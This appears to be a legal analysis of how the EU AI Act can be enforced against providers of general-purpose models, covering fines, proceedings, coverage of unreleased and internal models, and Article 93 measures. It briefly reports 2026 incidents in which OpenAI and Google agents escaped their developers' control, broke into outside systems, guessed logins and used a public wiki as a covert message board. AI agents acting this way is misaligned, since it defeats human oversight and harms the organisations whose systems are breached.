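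Christoph reports a lower maximum fine of 1% of turnover or €7.5 million for providers that fail to answer a request for information or deny access to a model. Article 101 has no such lower maximum. The figure may come from Article 99, which sets it for misleading answers to national authorities and to the bodies that certify AI systems. Under Article 101, a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million for a misleading answer to the Commission, rather than the €200 million that Christoph's figure implies.

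The maximum fine is still lower than under two other EU technology laws. Christoph puts the maximum at 6% of turnover for the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, and 4% for the General Data Protection Regulation.

#### Are there daily penalties?

A single fine may not persuade a very rich company to withdraw a profitable model. Other EU laws address this with periodic penalty payments, which grow each day a company fails to comply. The Commission can impose them under the Digital Services Act, and Sorainen (2026) reports that the online marketplace AliExpress could face them if it does not comply with a Commission decision.

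For general-purpose models, the Act mentions periodic penalty payments but does not expressly empower the Commission to impose them. Article 101 lists what the Commission must consider when fixing "the fine or periodic penalty payment", and the Implementing Regulation uses the term in its rules on time limits. But the sentence in Article 101 that grants the power to impose penalties mentions only fines. An authority needs a clear legal basis for a penalty, so these references are probably not enough. The Digital Omnibus created daily penalties for AI systems under the AI Office's supervision, so their absence for models is less likely to be an oversight.

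If a provider kept refusing after a fine, the Commission could presumably open a new case about the continued refusal. That would be much slower than a penalty that rises every day.

#### From the opening of proceedings to the court

The Commission first opens proceedings and investigates. If it still intends to impose a fine, it must send the provider its preliminary findings and let it respond. Under the Implementing Regulation, the provider has at least 21 days to respond in writing. The March draft had allowed as few as 14, according to CMS's *European Commission Proposes Implementing Regulation for AI Act Enforcement Proceedings* (2026). The response may not exceed 50 pages, excluding annexes with evidence. The Commission may ignore anything that arrives late.

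The provider can see the Commission's file only after it receives the findings. It gets the documents that the findings mention, with other companies' secrets blacked out. A few named outside lawyers and technical experts can generally read the documents on the file in full, but they must not share the contents with their client. Neither the provider nor these advisers can see the Commission's internal papers.

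The Commission has five years to impose a fine, counted from the conduct or, if the conduct continues, from the day it ends. Each investigative step restarts the five years, up to a limit of ten years in total. If a provider gives a misleading answer in September 2026, the Commission has until September 2031 to fine it. If the Commission sends another request about the matter in 2030, the five years restart and run to 2035. After September 2036 it can no longer impose a fine, unless a court case has suspended the period.

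The provider can challenge the fine before the Court of Justice of the European Union. The Court has unlimited jurisdiction over the fine, which means it can cancel, reduce or increase it.

### The September warning and what followed

At a briefing on 11 September 2026, the Commission raised the possibility of a recall after a journalist asked about incidents in which OpenAI's agents had acted outside the company's control. Six days earlier, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had used a wiki in Graz, Austria, as a message board. On the day of the briefing, researchers published details of a May attack by OpenAI agents on RubyGems, which distributes software packages.

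According to Cornelißen, who quotes the news agency AFP, the Commission's spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was "high time" for providers to get their advanced models under control and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall" models in extreme cases. The Austrian newspaper Heute's *EU droht KI-Firmen mit harten Strafen* (2026) presented this as a threat of bans. Regnier was describing existing powers and announced no measure against any company. He also made those powers sound more direct than they are, since Article 93 lets the Commission ask the provider to take these steps. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but "no longer unthinkable".

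By early December the Commission had not announced any Article 93 measure, binding commitment, interim measure or fine against any provider. If it opens proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic, it could eventually impose a fine without first requesting a withdrawal.

Timing could complicate such a case. OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed their break-ins in July, before Article 101 began to apply on 2 August. EU law generally forbids retroactive penalties, so both companies would probably argue that the Commission cannot fine them for anything they did before that date. The Commission could reply that the duties themselves had applied since August 2025. Its case would be stronger if it showed that a failure, such as an inadequate risk assessment, had continued after 2 August.

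Early cases under the Digital Services Act suggest that the Commission would take a while to fine a provider. Christoph recalls that the largest platforms' main duties began to apply in August 2023 and that the Commission opened proceedings against X within months. None of its early proceedings led to a fine in the first year.

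## Does any of this reach a model that is still being trained?

The incidents that led the Commission to question OpenAI and Anthropic happened during tests, and one of the OpenAI models involved had never been released. In July, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) cites OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" played the largest confirmed part. In September, Google said a Gemini model had entered the systems of three companies during a cybersecurity test, after finding information online and guessing login details.

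The Commission says the Act covers models that are still being trained. It told Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, that providers must assess and mitigate systemic risks "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". Pre-training is the first and usually the largest stage of training, in which a model acquires its general abilities. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to submit a report that the Act required on the May incident involving RubyGems. This suggests that the Commission applies the duty to report serious incidents to events during tests, at least when the company already has models on the market.

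Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, told Soares that experts have not agreed how far the AI Office can use its powers while a company is still testing a model. He said using those powers on unreleased models "raises complex interpretive questions".

### The argument that unreleased models are exempt

Gori describes the Act as "product legislation", and its scope depends on when a product reaches the market. Article 2(1)(a) covers companies that place general-purpose models on the EU market. For AI systems, it also covers "putting into service", which includes a company's own use, but the legislators did not extend this to models. The duties in Articles 52 to 55 fall on providers, and a company that has placed no model on the EU market is not a provider under Article 3.

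A model still in training may also fall outside the legal definition of a general-purpose model, because Article 3(63) leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before release. Mishcon de Reya reproduces two broader exclusions from Article 2. Under Article 2(8), the Act does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the company places it on the market or puts it into service. Article 2(6) exempts models and systems that a company develops and puts into service only for scientific research and development.

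Several legal commentaries follow this wording. Braun, Vallery and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Generative AI Under the European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act*, write that the Act does not cover models in research or prototyping before release. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* likewise describes the Act as covering only models that companies place on the EU market.

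### The argument that duties begin during training

Article 52 is hard to reconcile with a complete exemption for models in training. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks after its model meets the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold "or it becomes known that it will be met". Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112* page gives the legislators' reason, which is that companies allocate computation before they start training and so can know in advance that a model will pass the threshold. If a model in training could never be a general-purpose model, the words "will be met" would have almost no use. They would matter mainly for a company that released an early version and kept training it.

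Article 55(1)(b) is less conclusive. It requires providers to assess and mitigate risks that may stem from a model's "development", but this does not prove that the duty starts during training, because a provider could address some of these risks just before release. For example, if someone slipped harmful examples into the training data and gave the model a hidden behaviour, the provider could find and remove that behaviour once training had finished. The text on Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 114* page helps the Commission more, because it calls for evaluating a model "in particular prior to its first placing on the market".

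The Commission has based its position on these provisions. Its early question-and-answer document, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act*, treated Article 2(8) as the general rule and the duties to notify, document training and mitigate systemic risk as applying during development. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act* cited that document in April 2025 but still described the law on development as uncertain.

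In its guidelines three months later, the European Commission said that a model's lifecycle begins with the large pre-training run, after any smaller experimental runs. It expects providers of systemic-risk models to assess risks continuously from the start of that run, and more thoroughly at regular intervals and before key decisions. The guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them (Freshfields, *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, 2025).

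The company's plans matter on this reading. The question-and-answer document applies the early duties to models "intended for" the market, and the European Commission's FAQ mentions notification of models "to be placed on the EU market". A company that honestly plans to keep a model out of the EU could therefore argue that it has no duties during training. A company that says it has not decided is harder to classify, and the Commission would probably look at its budgets, customer contracts and earlier releases.

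The guidelines also give the Commission a less obvious argument, because they treat everything a provider does to a model after the large pre-training run as part of the same model. If OpenAI made its internal research model by further training a model already on sale in Europe, the Commission could argue that the research model was on the market too. This argument would fail if the research model came from a new pre-training run, so the Commission has good reason to ask which run a model came from before it argues about research exemptions.

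The provisions fit together most convincingly if duties for a model intended for the EU begin during training, but the Commission's power to enforce them is most secure after release. It can then request the documentation of training and testing and fine a provider that skipped the early risk assessment. Its power to enforce the duties during training depends much more on the lifecycle reading, which the EU courts have not yet settled.

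#### Does an escaped test count as real-world testing?

Article 2(8) does not exempt "testing in real world conditions". The Act uses this term for planned trials of AI systems outside a laboratory, so it may not cover the summer's incidents, even though the models reached the systems of real organisations. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, a commentary on medical AI, describes such trials as temporary tests with human participants and prior approval from the authorities. It also notes that the Act does not define "real-world conditions" in general terms.

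The companies could argue that they planned closed tests and that an escape is an accident, not a trial. The Commission could reply that a company should not keep an exemption for closed testing when its test was not closed. That reply fits the rule's purpose, though the definition favours the companies. Winning this point would only remove the exemption. The Commission would still have to show that the company had broken a duty, most likely one under Article 55.

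Gori draws a comparison with the EU's Product Liability Directive, which lets manufacturers argue in their defence that they lost control of a product unwillingly. For AI, he asks whether it is enough that the company did not want the incident, or whether regulators should examine what the company did to prevent it. Article 55 points towards the second approach, since it requires providers to assess and mitigate risks.

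#### What signatories have promised

The Code of Practice imposes duties during development more clearly than the Act does, but only on companies that signed it. Measure 1.2 requires them to assess and mitigate systemic risks throughout the model's lifecycle. Under Measure 4.2, they may "only proceed with the development", release or use of a model if they determine that its systemic risks are acceptable (both quoted in Pistillo, 2025, *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*).

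This is the closest the EU rules come to telling a developer when to stop training, but the signatory makes the decision itself. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, note that companies can set their own thresholds for acceptable risk, and that companies decide whether a model's capabilities have changed enough to require a new assessment. They also note that the Code requires detailed capability assessments only for external release. An internal model can therefore change for months without the kind of report a customer release would require.

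OpenAI and Anthropic have both signed the Code. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, suggested to Soares that regulators examine whether the two companies are keeping their promises under it, which include reassessing risks after serious incidents and reporting cyber incidents. The Commission can check this without first deciding every question about the Act's scope, but because the Code is voluntary, it can fine a company for a broken promise only if that also shows a breach of the Act.

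### Does using a model only inside the company count?

A company often uses a model internally long before releasing it. Pistillo, of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, mentions that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before its release. A company may also never release its best model and use it only internally, for instance to write code or to help develop the next model.

Internal versions of a model can be more dangerous than the ones customers get. Kwon and Casper explain that companies often use "helpful-only" models internally, which follow any request, and may give them access to private code or let them start training runs. The chatbot an ordinary customer uses has safeguards and lacks these permissions.

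Pistillo finds four routes by which the Act could cover internal use:

- A company puts an AI system into service when it supplies the system for its own use in the Union.
- A company may also place a system on the market by supplying it for use in its own business, because "commercial activity" in EU product law does not have to mean a sale.
- Staff in the EU who use the system make the company a "deployer" there, wherever it built the system.
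- The Act covers systems used outside the EU if their output is used in the Union, for example when European staff use research results from an internal system abroad.

The second route is the weakest, as Pistillo recognises, because it removes most of the difference between placing a product on the market and putting it into service. All four routes also concern AI systems, while Articles 53 to 55 concern models. Pistillo connects the two through recital 97, under which a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into its own AI system and puts that system into service. A model needs such a system, with tools and permissions, to do most useful work inside a company.

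The same recital, as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, exempts a model used for purely internal processes that are not essential for providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. But its next sentence adds that systemic-risk models "should always be subject to the relevant obligations". In its question-and-answer document, the European Commission read this to mean that a systemic-risk model could not benefit from the exemption. The guidelines do not repeat this reading in their example of internal use. Weil's *Are you a GPAI model provider* says "Generally, no" on whether the Act applies to a model used only internally, and sets only the two conditions about essential processes and people's rights.

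The Commission's earlier reading fits the recital better, because the word "always" would otherwise add little. But a recital can only help interpret an article, not override it, and Article 2(1)(a) still refers only to placing models on the market. Pistillo's best reply is that exempting internal general-purpose models would be odd, because the Act would then cover internal systems built on weaker, specialised models but not those built on the most capable ones.

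Another argument does not depend on systemic risk. Kwon and Casper report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said AI writes about 90% of the company's internal code. If a model writes most of the code behind a product, it is arguably essential for providing that product. The Commission could then treat internal use of the model as placing it on the market under the Commission's own guidelines, although it has not publicly applied them this way.

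#### When is AI research "scientific research"?

A company might still rely on Article 2(6)'s exclusion for scientific research. Pistillo considers the exclusion narrow because science must be the sole purpose of both developing and using the model. Under recital 25 (reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu), other AI systems used for research remain subject to the Act. The recital also distinguishes scientific research from "product-oriented" research.

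The Act defines neither term, so Pistillo looks to REACH, the EU's regulation on chemicals. REACH describes scientific research as work under controlled conditions with less than one tonne of a substance a year, and treats product research separately. Applied to AI, this distinction would exempt a small model that researchers train to deceive so they can study deception, but not a model that a company uses to make its next commercial model cheaper to train.

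The comparison has limits. The Large Hadron Collider is scientific research on an enormous scale, and EU data protection law counts technological development and privately funded research as science. AI research can also change purpose, as when a company builds a theoretical discovery into a product a year later. Kwon and Casper cite a warning that companies could avoid the Act by organising commercial work as research.

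Pistillo's argument does not cover training alone. Apollo Research's *Internal Deployment of AI Models and Systems in the EU AI Act* (2025), a summary of his memo, places pre-training and later training outside the Act until a company deploys the model internally or externally. This reading is narrower than the Commission's lifecycle reading. Andrš also argues that models never released publicly may fall under the Act, and warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope.

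### What could the Commission ask during a 100-day run?

Suppose a company trains a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, spread evenly over 100 days:

3 × 10²⁶ ÷ 100 = 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP a day

10²⁵ ÷ (3 × 10²⁴) ≈ 3.3 days

The model passes the threshold on day 4, but the company knew before the run began that it would use 30 times the threshold. The European Commission therefore expects companies to estimate the computation before a large run, and the two weeks for notification start once the estimate shows that the model will pass the threshold. If the company makes its estimate 30 days before the run, its notification is due 16 days before the run. If the two weeks started only when the model passed the threshold, the company could notify the Commission as late as day 18, with about 17% of the run complete.

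The notification must give the estimated computation to two significant figures, here 3.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and explain how the company calculated it. A company that wants to contest the classification can submit forecasts of benchmark results. It cannot rely on planned safeguards, because the Commission treats those as ways to reduce a systemic risk and not as proof that there is none.

The table applies these rules to a company that already sells other models in the EU and to one that does not. "Inference" marks steps that neither the Act nor the Commission's guidance expressly settles.

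| Moment | Company with models on the EU market | Company with none |
|---|---|---|
| Before the run | Notification, if it intends to release the new model in the EU. Information about the run, if necessary to check its released models (inference) | Notification, if it intends an EU release. Otherwise probably nothing (inference) |
| Day 4 | Risk assessment and cybersecurity for the new model, on the lifecycle reading. The Commission could send a formal request about them (inference) | The same if it intends an EU release, but the company can argue that it is not yet a provider (inference) |
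| Internal use | Documents and access to the model, if it comes from the same pre-training run as a released model or if internal use counts as placing on the market (inference) | The same, but only if internal use counts as placing on the EU market (inference) |
| After EU release | All the powers in Articles 91 to 93, including requests about how the company trained the model | The same |

The Commission has much more leverage over the first company. It can ask about security at a data centre that hosts both released and unreleased models, because the answer is relevant to the released ones. Under the Code, a signatory must also tell the Commission how it has used a model to develop others, and how it plans to develop that model further over the next six months. Pistillo quotes both requirements.

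The second company may not have a representative in the EU, since Article 54 only requires it to appoint one before releasing a model. The Commission may also not know that the company is training a model. Kwon and Casper call this a circular problem because regulators need information to start oversight, but can only compel the company to provide it through oversight.

The Commission's access to models during training is less certain than some reports suggest. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 does not expressly limit evaluations to released models, so the Commission could ask to test a checkpoint, a copy of the model saved partway through training. The company could object that the checkpoint is not yet a general-purpose model under Article 3(63). The Commission would have a stronger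 case if the company had already notified it of the model as one it intended to sell in Europe.

### Could Article 93 stop the run?

Restriction, withdrawal and recall would not stop training because they are market measures. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, also spoke to Soares about restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". The power to request compliance with Articles 53 and 54 would not help much either, since a company can correct its documentation while training continues.

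The Commission could still argue that it may request a pause in training to mitigate a systemic risk, once an evaluation has raised serious concern. Article 93 does not limit mitigation measures to released models, and a pause can reduce a risk that arises during training. But the Commission would have to infer this power, because the legislators listed the strongest market measures by name and did not list a halt to development. Given that omission and Article 2(8), a court would probably want clearer wording before accepting a power to stop a training run.

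A milder request would be easier to defend. Pandit suggested restricting a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problems. In the summer's cases, that would have addressed the immediate danger without stopping research.

A 100-day training run could also easily end before the Commission makes a request. Even if the Commission received the notification on day 18 and had a finished evaluation the same day, the company would normally have at least 10 working days to respond, so the request could go out around day 32. In practice, the Commission would also need time to consult the AI Board, arrange access and test the model. In urgent cases it may act without a prior hearing, but it would still need the evaluation.

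A binding commitment avoids some of these problems because the company proposes it. A company could offer to pause training at a certain checkpoint until outside experts had tested the model. The Commission could make that promise binding, provided it accepted that the unfinished model already counted as a model with systemic risk. There may be political support for such an offer. In September, Amodei called for a slowdown so that safety research could catch up, and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen then said she would bring the leading companies together to discuss how to "pace" the technology.

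The commitment would have to cover more than one model to be of much use. Pandit warns that a provider can say it has shut down the model in question and now uses another. Under the Commission's guidelines, a model that is trained further is still the same model, so the commitment would still apply, but a new pre-training run would produce a legally new model, which the commitment might not cover.
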